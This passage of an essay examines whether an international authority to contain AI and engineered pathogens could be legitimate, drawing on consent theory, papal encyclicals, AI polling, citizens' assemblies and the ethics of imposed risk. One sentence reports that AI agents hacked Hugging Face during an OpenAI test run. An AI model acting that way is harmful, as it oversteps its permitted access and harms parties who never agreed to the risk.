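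The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends state consent in *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010) and later essays. He doubts that a world parliament would treat people as equals, because some populations have far more at stake in a given global decision than others, and because the parties, newspapers and associations that help citizens understand politics are weak above the state level. He prefers a fair association of democratic states, in which governments that really represent their people negotiate treaties on fair terms and are free to refuse them.

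Christiano's view explains why an elected government's consent deserves more respect than a dictator's. Its two obvious problems are that most people don't live in the kind of state it requires, and that bargaining between countries as unequal as the United States and Nepal is rarely fair. Christiano accepts that the existing system falls well short of his ideal, which he uses as a standard for reforming it.

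Christiano's ideal would also let one state block or undermine an agreement that everyone else needs, so he limits the freedom to refuse. He argues that some aims are morally compulsory, including peace and the prevention of global environmental catastrophe. A state that stays out of an agreement to pursue them owes the others a reasonable explanation, such as that the treaty is unfair or would not work. If it merely wants to benefit from other countries' sacrifices, they may pressure it.

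It is hard to decide who should judge the explanation. If a state judges its own case, the limit will hardly restrain it. If the other states judge, a country's refusal protects it only when its opponents find the refusal reasonable. That protection would be much weaker than a right to say no for a small country facing a coalition that wants to close its reactors.

In *Against Consent* (2012), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that international law favors the status quo too much, because any country that would lose from a change can decline it. Suppose 190 states would each gain 10 from a rule and three states would each lose 20. The total gain would be 1,900 and the total loss only 60. The winners could compensate the losers, but offering payments would give other states a reason to pretend that they would lose too. Guzman would accept more rules that bind states without their individual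 agreement.

The calculation is persuasive when everyone knows the costs. In disputes over security, the costs are often unknown, and a government that refuses may have noticed a danger the majority missed. The losses may also be impossible to compensate. No payment would have persuaded Stalin to let foreign inspectors map his factories as possible bombing targets.

In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), the legal scholar Nico Krisch describes growing pressure to bypass state consent when states find it too slow for providing global public goods. These are benefits, such as a stable climate, that no country can be shut out of. He finds that powerful states tend to respond by acting alone, in small groups or through informal bodies, and that the pressure has mostly not produced formal laws that bind unwilling states. If he is right, weakening the consent rule may leave decisions to the strongest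 governments rather than a world majority. The two-state council and the threat of sabotage both fit that pattern.

Buchanan and Keohane take a middle position. They deny that state consent is enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have no real alternative to signing. In their 2006 standard, they ask for the continuing consent of democratic states. They also ask that an institution avoid serious injustice, do better than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. Outsiders must also be able to get enough reliable information to challenge the institution's claims.

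A containment authority could meet much of this standard, but the demand for information would be hard to satisfy. An agency cannot publish a weapon design or a dangerous training method to prove that the ban was right. It could let independent experts from many countries see the evidence in secret, though everyone else would have to trust those experts.

Other theories of legitimacy don't require consent. As Rost explains, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority was legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. Everyone already has reason not to start an epidemic, so a competent biosafety agency might be legitimate by this standard. But people need to be able to assess its record, and fifty years without a disaster would look the same whether a containment agency had prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

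### Whether an international body can be democratic

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that voters could ever control such bodies directly. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) he pointed out that citizens have little influence over foreign policy even in well-established democracies. An international body is further away, its decisions are harder to follow, and its members share too little identity to accept heavy losses for one another's sake. He preferred to call these organisations bureaucratic bargaining systems. He thought governments should treat the loss of democracy as a drawback when they create one, though he didn't want to abolish those that exist.

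Size alone is probably not the obstacle. About 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election, and Europeans have directly elected a parliament across national borders since 1979. But the European example also supports Dahl's argument. The German judges noted in 2009 that each member of that parliament represented about 67,000 people in Malta and 857,000 in Germany. Small countries want extra seats relative to their population before they join, which gives large countries reason to complain that their citizens' votes count for less.

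In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argue against the sceptics that international bodies can improve democracy within countries by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and giving the public better information. An inspectorate that exposed a secret weapons programme would tell citizens something their government had hidden.

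Dahl himself argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had never really controlled decisions about nuclear war, having left them to a small group of people. The realistic alternative to a distant international authority may therefore be a few national officials whom voters control hardly any better. That weakens the democratic objection to containment, though it doesn't show that voters would control the international authority.

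### The Catholic argument for an authority founded on consent

Popes have defended a world authority for more than sixty years and have tied it to consent from the start. John XXIII issued the encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, a formal letter on Church teaching, in April 1963, six months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that public authority exists to serve the common good and has to be effective enough to do so (Vatican, 1963). In his view, equal and separate governments can no longer solve some problems, above all the security of the whole world, through treaties and meetings. He concludes that the moral order requires a public authority whose power extends as far as those problems do.

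John adds that nobody may impose this authority by force and that it "must be set up with the consent of all nations". If powerful countries imposed it, he argues, others would fear that it served a few interests or a single state, and this fear would make it work badly. He also says that nations are right to resist an authority they have not freely accepted, so he values consent for more than making the authority effective.

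*Pacem in Terris* holds that the moral order requires a worldwide authority and that nations must consent to it. These demands conflict if the authority is needed and a nation refuses, and the encyclical gives no rule for that case. It also refers to the consent of nations without saying how a people would give it, which leaves open whether a dictator's signature would count.

John limited the authority through subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should handle only what lower ones cannot. He wanted the authority to take on problems too grave, vast or urgent for individual states, but not to restrict their sphere of action or take over their functions. An agency that closed a country's enrichment plants would seem to violate this limit, unless making bomb material was never a proper function of a state.

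Later popes kept the idea. Benedict XVI called for a true world political authority in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) and listed disarmament among its tasks. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), Francis warned against concentrating too much power in one person or elite and asked for more effective world organisations.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, which Leo signed on 15 May 2026, applies Catholic social teaching to AI. The theologian Martina Bär reports in *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity* that he calls for an international ban on autonomous lethal weapons, renewed cooperation between states and an international order that can place political limits on technological power. Such an order could include an authority above states, but Bär mentions none. States could agree to a weapons ban and closer cooperation by ordinary treaty, and on this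 reading Leo asks for less than John XXIII did.

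## Whether populations can give informed consent

John XXIII wanted a world authority to rest on the consent of all nations. If governments acted on this by holding a referendum in every country on an authority over AI or engineered pathogens, and most people voted Yes, the authority would have popular consent. Whether that consent was informed would depend on what the voters knew and how freely they chose. Doctors and ethicists have spent decades working out how to judge this for individual patients.

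### Conditions borrowed from medicine

In 1947, after trying Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, American judges wrote a code that made voluntary consent essential to any experiment on a human being. Courts later required doctors to explain the risks of ordinary treatment too. Medical ethicists such as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress look for four things when a patient agrees, and each has a counterpart for a population:

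- Disclosure. A surgeon has to explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Voters would need to know which of the five powers the authority would have, what it would cost them, how their country could leave, and what might happen without it.
- Understanding. A surgeon can ask a patient to repeat the explanation in her own words. Nobody can do that with billions of voters, and about 2.2 billion people had no internet access in 2025.
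- Voluntariness. A patient can freely agree to surgery even if she will die without it, but not if the surgeon threatens her. In the same way, a dangerous technology doesn't make a vote unfree, but a threat to bomb or bankrupt any country that votes No does.
- Competence. A patient has to be able to weigh the decision. Parents decide for young children, and roughly three in ten of the world's people are under 18. Critics of democracy also doubt that most adults can weigh something this technical.

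A referendum differs from medical consent because a patient who refuses surgery decides only for herself, whereas voters who lose a referendum must still live under the authority. If 60 percent of well-informed voters say Yes, the other 40 percent have given an informed refusal. A population can therefore give at most the informed consent of a majority, under a voting rule that the losers also accept.

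Even an informed majority is hard to detect. Suppose 55 percent of voters vote Yes and 60 percent understand the proposal. Between 15 and 55 percent of voters could have both understood it and voted Yes, and counting the ballots would not show the actual share.

A reasonable standard for informed consent is that most voters could learn the main features of the authority and the main alternatives, and that nobody with a stake in the result controlled what they heard. Requiring every voter to understand every clause would be unfair, since no national constitution would meet that standard, and neither would many patients who consent to treatment.

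### When the reasons are dangerous to publish

Disclosure is the condition for informed consent that containment makes hardest to meet. In Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made nuclear bomb, President Roosevelt tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government could not explain the ban in any detail, because doing so would tell people how to destroy a city. Bostrom expects such a ban to face enormous legal and political challenges. He adds that an opponent might publish the secret to argue that the ban was useless or did more harm than good. If that happened, the open debate that informed consent requires would defeat the ban.

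Voters need good evidence that a danger exists, and they can usually have it without instructions for creating the danger. After Hiroshima everybody knew what an atomic bomb could do, and the US government published its consultants' plan for controlling atomic energy without publishing a bomb design. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria described the threat to immune systems, not a procedure for making the bacteria. Informing voters is harder when the warning itself reveals most of the method. If a government announced that people could make a plague from things in their kitchens, some of them would try.

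Patients in a blind drug trial can give informed consent without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo, because they know what the doctors are withholding, why, and for how long. Voters could similarly approve a law that let an authority keep weapon designs secret, if reviewers from rival countries checked that it hid nothing else. This would work for pathogens and probably for most AI research, but not for Bostrom's bomb, because the government could not even say what kind of thing it was hiding.

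Secrecy also gives power to whoever controls the secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project during the war, won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked his information, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. He persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard correctly thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly.

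Even the people planning for war did not know the basic facts. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. The public knew still less, and some officials preferred it that way. One report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed concern about impressing "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" on democratic peoples while the populations of police states remained unaware of them.

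Some of this secrecy was probably avoidable. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren separates the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that come from assumptions about strategy. A bomb design has to stay secret under any strategy, but a government can choose whether to tell its citizens how many bombs it has. But van Buuren concludes that no strategy makes nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. If so, an international authority would share this problem with existing national arsenals.

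### Dahl's case against rule by experts

Robert Dahl worried for decades that the public might not know enough to decide nuclear policy, but he did not conclude that experts should decide instead. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016). Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, argues against what he calls guardianship, the idea, familiar from Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He gave the lecture in Santiago while General Pinochet ruled Chile.

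Dahl chose nuclear weapons because he thought they were the best case for guardianship, since no other policy was so complex or could affect so many people. Yet the central decisions were moral ones, such as whether it is permissible to threaten nuclear war in order to prevent it, whether there would be any point in destroying Soviet cities if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American ones, and when it would be better to surrender. Dahl saw no reason to think strategists and physicists were especially good at such questions, and he suspected that their work might even weaken their moral sense.

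He also doubted their practical judgement. American planners had put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder. Critics had predicted this with little more than common sense. In 1982 the centre that was supposed to warn of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. A former keeper of the briefcase containing the president's nuclear codes said that no president in his time could open it himself.

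Dahl's best argument is that expertise can improve an estimate of the odds but cannot determine which gamble to prefer. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment 72 percent chose the certain option, but only 22 percent chose it when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

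This argument counts against referendums as well as experts, because whoever writes the question can influence the answer. It also leaves open how voters should judge the odds. Experts could supply the probabilities and the public could decide how much risk to accept, but experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Voters would therefore have to choose which experts to believe, and that choice would largely determine whether they accept the risk.

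Dahl distinguishes delegating authority from giving it up. Citizens can take back what they delegate, whereas people living under guardians could recover their authority only by revolution. Technical staff are not guardians in his sense if they advise an agency that governments can overrule or abolish. An authority would come close to guardianship if nobody could dismiss its directors and no country could leave it. Dahl's argument is therefore much stronger against such an authority than against having experts run inspections.

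### From atomic control to world government

In surveys about the atomic bomb, Americans seemed to want several incompatible things. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70 percent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90 percent thought their country could not keep the secret for long. In October, 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council, which might have enforced such an agreement.

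Opinion was also unstable. In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States. About 54 percent said yes. The difference from the 17 percent of ten months earlier may be due partly to different wording and partly to events between the two polls. By October 1947 about 60 percent wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs in quantity, and their support for control or opposition to it might have rested on that false belief.

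*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024) provides the best recent evidence on public attitudes to world government. Between 2018 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed almost 42,000 people online in 17 countries that together hold 54 percent of the world's population. They randomly assigned each person one version of the proposal. One group read only the words "world government". A second read that it would represent people through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third read that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read both descriptions.

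| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Ghassim and Pauli assigned the versions at random, so the descriptions almost certainly caused the differences. Adding democracy to the description raised support by 19 points when countries were weighted equally. Someone who wants an elected world government has not endorsed the main MIRI draft for AI, which gives power to two governments and lets nobody vote for the council.

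The fully described version won majorities in every country except the United States, from 56 percent in Russia to about 80 percent in the most supportive countries. Among Americans who answered, 55 percent opposed it. Nearly 31 percent of the American sample skipped the question. If Americans skipped every version at similar rates, about 31 percent of those asked supported the fully described one. In Britain, where the polling company offered a "don't know" option, 22 percent gave no opinion. In the other 15 countries the figure was never above 1 percent.

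Surveys that leave out a "don't know" option can produce opinions that people don't have. In a well-known American experiment, about a third of respondents gave a view on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. Ghassim and Pauli left the option out because many people who picked "no opinion" in a pilot survey then wrote an opinion in the comments. Even so, 28 of the 69 points in the last row of the table came from people who only "somewhat" supported the idea.

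The question also left out much that an informed voter would ask about, such as who would decide which issues were global, what taxes the government could raise, whether a country could leave, and what would happen to one that disobeyed. Ghassim and Pauli go too far when they write that reformers have "strong popular mandates" for their plans. Their experiment refutes the common belief that most people everywhere reject the idea of a world government, but answering a survey does not give anyone permission to act, as a mandate would.

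### Polls on slowing or banning AI

Most of the detailed polling on banning advanced AI is American. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited online, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. The proposed ban would make "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" illegal "for the time being", until research proved such systems would be safe. The alternatives were no regulation, or guardrails, meaning compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models.

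| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Sixty-three percent of voters preferred a ban when the alternative was no rules, but only 21 percent did when guardrails were an option. The same people gave both answers, and the descriptions of the ban were nearly identical, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a result. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63 percent mainly as a rejection of having no rules, which seems right. The results show why consent requires knowing the alternatives. However, the guardrails option assumed that safety measures could prevent AI "from evading human control". MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence, and a voter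 who agreed with them might choose differently.

Some of the most impressive numbers come from one-sided questions. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human systems "until they can demonstrate they can control them". The statement left out any drawbacks, means of enforcement or foreign competitors. On a question about priorities, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" over giving developers freedom to innovate. At least 53 percent must have given both answers, since 82 and 71 add up to 153. Those people want limits on AI but also want their country to stay ahead, and a treaty with China would probably require equal limits.

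Support was lower when the institute asked about working with other countries. It described shared safety standards and gave arguments on both sides, including the objection that agreements could "give foreign governments influence over U.S. companies" while China continued without restrictions. Fifty-five percent were in favour, 26 percent were against and the rest were unsure. Among Republicans, 49 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. A purely American safety review, which the institute also presented with objections, got 65 percent support. The ten-point gap may partly reflect dislike of foreign influence, though the two questions differed in other ways. The question about other countries also covered only shared standards, a milder proposal than the main MIRI draft, which would allow a Chinese official to stop a training run in California.

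Cost and enforcement don't always reduce support. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred cheaper climate agreements, but also preferred ones with more members and a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. More recently, researchers asked Americans and Western Europeans about a scheme that would price carbon worldwide and share the money among everyone on Earth. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans supported it, even after being told that the average person in their country would lose money.

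*Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes two checks on that result. In one, people said how many policies on a list they supported without saying which, so they had no reason to give a flattering answer. The researchers found no sign of exaggeration. In the other, about six in ten preferred a political programme that included the scheme. This is good evidence that many people will accept a real cost for a global benefit. But paying more for petrol is very different from letting inspectors into a workplace, and both studies offer little evidence of how people would react to a military strike on a country that refused to join.

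The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, tried to inform people before asking them. Its 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults defined terms such as "superhuman AI" and measured how well respondents understood them. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent said nobody should develop such AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or ever. The full report (Future of Life Institute, 2025) adds that slightly under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, and that international scientific organisations were among the bodies people most wanted to determine how AI develops, ahead of the companies. Definitions help, but a few paragraphs from an organisation with a strong view provide much less information than a patient would expect from a surgeon.

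News headlines in the autumn of 2026 differed on whether Americans wanted to pause AI development or only slow it. On 10 September Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Eight days later CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could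 Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

Together, these polls make it very likely that most Americans want more control over AI than they have, but they don't show how many would accept a particular treaty. Pollsters choose which options to offer and can ask a different question next month, while a treaty has one text and binds even people who never answered a poll. Respondents also don't have to choose between things they want, as voters would if the treaty limited both American and Chinese companies.

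### What Irish voters knew about the Treaty of Lisbon

A binding vote gives people a better reason to learn about the issue, but many still don't. In June 2008 Ireland was the only member of the European Union to hold a referendum on the Treaty of Lisbon. The treaty amended earlier treaties clause by clause and was almost unreadable without them. Ireland's European commissioner, Charlie McCreevy, said he had not read it from cover to cover and that no sane person would. Fifty-three percent of voters chose No, on a turnout of 53 percent.

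In a Eurobarometer survey taken straight after the vote, 22 percent of No voters said they had not known enough about the treaty, the most common reason given. Research for the Irish government later put the figure at 42 percent, counting everyone who mentioned a lack of information or understanding. About a third of voters wrongly thought that the treaty would bring conscription into a European army, and some may have voted No for that reason.

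The campaign slogan "If you don't know, vote No" was reasonable advice. A patient who doesn't understand an operation can sensibly refuse it, and rejecting the treaty left the existing European rules in place. The advice is less safe if a technology is about to become dangerous, because a No vote then leaves people exposed to a risk they may not understand either. But the government asking for a Yes vote is also the one describing the danger, so voters have some reason to be suspicious.

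Ireland voted again in October 2009. The government had obtained guarantees on taxation, abortion and military neutrality, as well as a promise that each country would keep its commissioner. This time 67 percent voted Yes, on a turnout of 59 percent. Voters said they understood the treaty better, which suggests that a longer campaign can improve a choice. But the Irish economy had also collapsed, and many people thought they needed Europe's help, so better information was not the only reason the result changed. Governments are also more likely to repeat a referendum after a No than after a Yes, so a final Yes may overstate how far the public consented.

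### Citizens' assemblies

A few hundred people would be far easier to inform than a few billion. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested choosing about a thousand citizens at random, letting them study an issue for perhaps a year, and publishing their conclusions. Governments have since tried smaller versions. Organisers usually invite people by lottery and then choose among the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners on several sides, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained moderators, and vote.

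Few people accept invitations to citizens' assemblies. For the UK's 2020 climate assembly, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, received about 1,750 replies and chose 110 people from them. They also balanced the group by level of concern about climate change, since worried people might have been keener to attend. But they could not correct for every difference between people who give up several weekends for politics and people who don't.

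Small groups can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 percent of a population would support a containment treaty after studying it, a random group of 100 would fail to produce a majority for it about 18 percent of the time. With Dahl's thousand members, the chance falls below 0.1 percent.

People who take part in organized discussions of policy often change their minds. In 2019 researchers at Stanford University brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend of discussions in Texas. At the start, 79 percent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally. By the end, 40 percent did. Such changes suggest that many poll answers are first reactions. They don't prove that the later answers are wiser, because moderators and briefing papers can influence people too. On AI, where experts disagree so much,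 the choice of speakers could largely decide the outcome.

The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together a sample of the world's population to discuss climate change. Organisers chose 100 places by lottery, with crowded areas more likely to be picked, and asked local groups to recruit several candidates near each one. A second lottery picked 100 members who roughly matched the world's population. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, and sent a declaration to the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that farmers and teachers from dozens of countries can discuss a global problem together. But no government had promised to act on the declaration, and hardly anybody outside the assembly had heard of it.

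Assemblies on AI have so far focused on matters other than a ban. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents what role Europe should play in AI. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a group of technology companies organised online discussions among Americans and Indians about how AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, should behave. Companies can use the answers to design better products, but the participants were not deciding who should have authority over those companies. A useful assembly on containment would have to study an actual treaty, including its inspectors, its penalties and its treatment of countries that stay out.

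An assembly that examined secret evidence on everyone's behalf would only partly solve the disclosure problem, because each additional member who sees the evidence makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 members independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Members could safely see proof that a danger exists, such as the results of tests on a model, but showing them how to build a weapon would be reckless.

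The larger problem is that people outside the assembly have still not consented. Its members resemble their fellow citizens, but those citizens didn't choose them and can't remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such a group the final say requires the public to defer blindly. An assembly is meant to let its members learn and reconsider, but once they have changed their minds, they no longer think as the public does. Defenders compare assemblies to juries, whose verdicts people accept without having heard the evidence. But juries decide single cases under laws that voters can change, whereas an assembly that created a permanent authority would be making the law.

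In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the 2005 referendum 57.7 percent of voters agreed, just short of the 60 percent required. The province voted again in 2009, after officials had drawn maps of the large new districts and both sides had received public money to campaign. Support fell to 39 percent. The assembly's near-unanimous vote did not predict what the public would accept once it saw more of the details.

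Ireland had better results on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence over five weekends, and 64 percent of the members who voted wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in May 2018 voters repealed the constitutional ban by 66 percent to 34. The assembly gave the public arguments that ordinary people had already tested, and the public still made the decision. This is probably the most promising model for a containment treaty, at least in countries with a free press and fair elections. The process took 18 months from the first session on abortion to the referendum. If a danger developed faster than that, a government might have to act first and seek approval afterwards, as a doctor does with a patient who arrives unconscious. But the doctor has to ask for consent as soon as the patient wakes up, while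 a government whose reasons must stay secret might never be able to ask for it.

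## Imposed risk and states that refuse

A government that acts first and seeks approval afterwards may never get its people's consent. Supporters of containment reply that the people who build dangerous technology don't ask for consent either. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) reports that in 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

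If a technology could kill people on every continent, everyone alive could make the same complaint. The argument runs as follows:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement wrongs them in much the same way as ruling them without their agreement.
2. Building certain technologies exposes people everywhere to such a risk.
3. Most of those people never agreed to it.
4. Leaving the technology uncontained therefore also subjects people to the power of others without their consent.

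If the argument works, critics cannot reject a containment authority merely because people never consented to it, since people never consented to the danger either. The argument does not show that having an authority would be better than having none.

### Scarry on nuclear weapons

Elaine Scarry, who teaches aesthetics at Harvard University, makes a version of this argument in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She says in Ablow's *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (2019) that because a very small number of people have to be able to launch nuclear weapons, neither the population nor Congress can take part in the decision to go to war. Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014) quotes her comparing nuclear weapons with torture, in which the injured give "zero consent". She says conventional war allows many levels of consent. For example, a legislature can refuse to declare war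 and soldiers can refuse to fight.

Scarry's comparison mixes two groups of people. If Congress had to vote before any launch, Americans would regain some control over their own wars, but the people being bombed would still have no say. Civilians under conventional bombing have no say either, so her contrast fits soldiers better than it fits everyone else. She thinks better oversight would not be enough and argues for abolition. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she calls the weapons "utterly incompatible with governance". Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* reasonably raises the question of how abolition would come about. States could abolish the weapons by ordinary treaty, so her argument does not by itself require an authority above states.

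Scarry has a good answer to the claim that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes harm. She told Ablow that if launching a nuclear attack takes 10,000 steps, governments have already completed 9,999 and only the order remains. She says American officials nevertheless called the harm "hypothetical" in 1995, when the International Court of Justice was considering whether nuclear weapons were legal.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

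The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, applies the same demand for consent to AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

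The Statement requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, and it does not specify whose support counts. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and that his institute had. But the poll it released with the Statement covered only Americans. If everyone exposed to the risk deserves a say, so do Nigerians and Indonesians. A worldwide majority could lift the ban even if most people in a hundred countries opposed it, while giving each country a veto might keep the ban in place forever.

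### Whether being at risk is like being ruled

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, defines authority as the moral power to require action. If someone has authority over you, you have a duty, within limits, to do something because they told you to. A company that might cause a catastrophe does not claim this power. A laboratory in California may put a farmer in Peru at risk without ever giving the farmer an order, whereas a containment authority might search the farm.

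The legal philosopher John Oberdiek tries to close this gap. He argues that people who impose a risk claim authority over someone else's life, and compares them to people who lay death traps in someone's path. The victim may never step on one but has fewer safe places to walk. Maheshwari and Nyholm think this leaves out something important, because the companies in their examples actually held power over others rather than only claiming it. They say the wrong is domination, which means living under a power that someone else can use at will. An enslaved person with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes, because the master could at any time.

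Nuclear weapons come closest to a form of rule because they allow domination. A president who can destroy a foreign city can also threaten to do so unless that country's government obeys. An accident is less like rule. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) notes that AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run in the summer of 2026. The test harmed a company that had not agreed to the risk, but OpenAI was not trying to make Hugging Face do anything.

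The first premise is therefore too strong. Imposing a grave risk can be as bad as ruling people without their consent, and imposing a risk of extinction may be worse, but it is usually a different wrong, because a vote can make a ruler answerable without removing the ruler's powers but does not make a pathogen less deadly. The idea of domination also counts against many designs for containment, since an authority that could close any laboratory at its own discretion would dominate people even if it never closed one.

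### When everyone has a veto

A rule that nobody may impose a risk on anyone who objects would create "a society of stalemates", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk. If one person in a million objected to a technology, about 8,000 people worldwide could each forbid it. They could also forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers other people.

A rule that forbids any course someone objects to cannot be followed when the technology is dangerous. Some people would object to building it, and others would object to being stopped from building it. The rule would therefore forbid both courses, even though one of them has to happen.

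Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with solving the problem by setting a minimum level of risk below which no rights are violated. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they can't easily explain why a small chance of killing someone would not. Philosophers have proposed several other solutions to the deadlock, and these do not all favour the same side.

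**The harm principle.** John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This favours containment, because someone who builds a plague endangers other people. However, the principle leaves open how likely the harm must be to justify a restriction, and who may impose it. Mill also accepted that people can harm others by failing to act, so a patient who dies because a ban delayed a cure might have a complaint too.

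**The heaviest burden.** Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, we choose between options by comparing the strongest objection that any one person has to each. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection is the strongest because the theory doesn't let us add the small complaints together.

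Surprisingly, the same rule can favour building superintelligence. Suppose that building it has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it would raise a dying patient's chance of survival from 10 to 50 percent. Including the risk of catastrophe, the patient's chance would be 47.5 percent, which is 37.5 percentage points higher than under a ban. A healthy person's chance would be about 5 points lower. The patient's objection to a ban is therefore stronger than a healthy person's objection to building it, and under the rule it prevails even if there is one such patient and eight billion healthy people.

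Some contractualists would judge an imposed risk by the harm people end up suffering. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. If ten million people like Jeb each face a one-in-a-million risk, about ten of them will suffer such an injury, and on this view the injury counts in full even before anyone knows who the victims are. Endörfer applies this only to harm that will almost certainly happen to somebody. But a 5 percent chance that everyone dies leaves a 95 percent chance that nobody does. Contractualists could therefore discount that risk while counting the falling debris in full, which seems backwards. Endörfer wrote about routine activities such as air travel, and the approach needs changing before anyone applies it to a single risk that threatens everyone.

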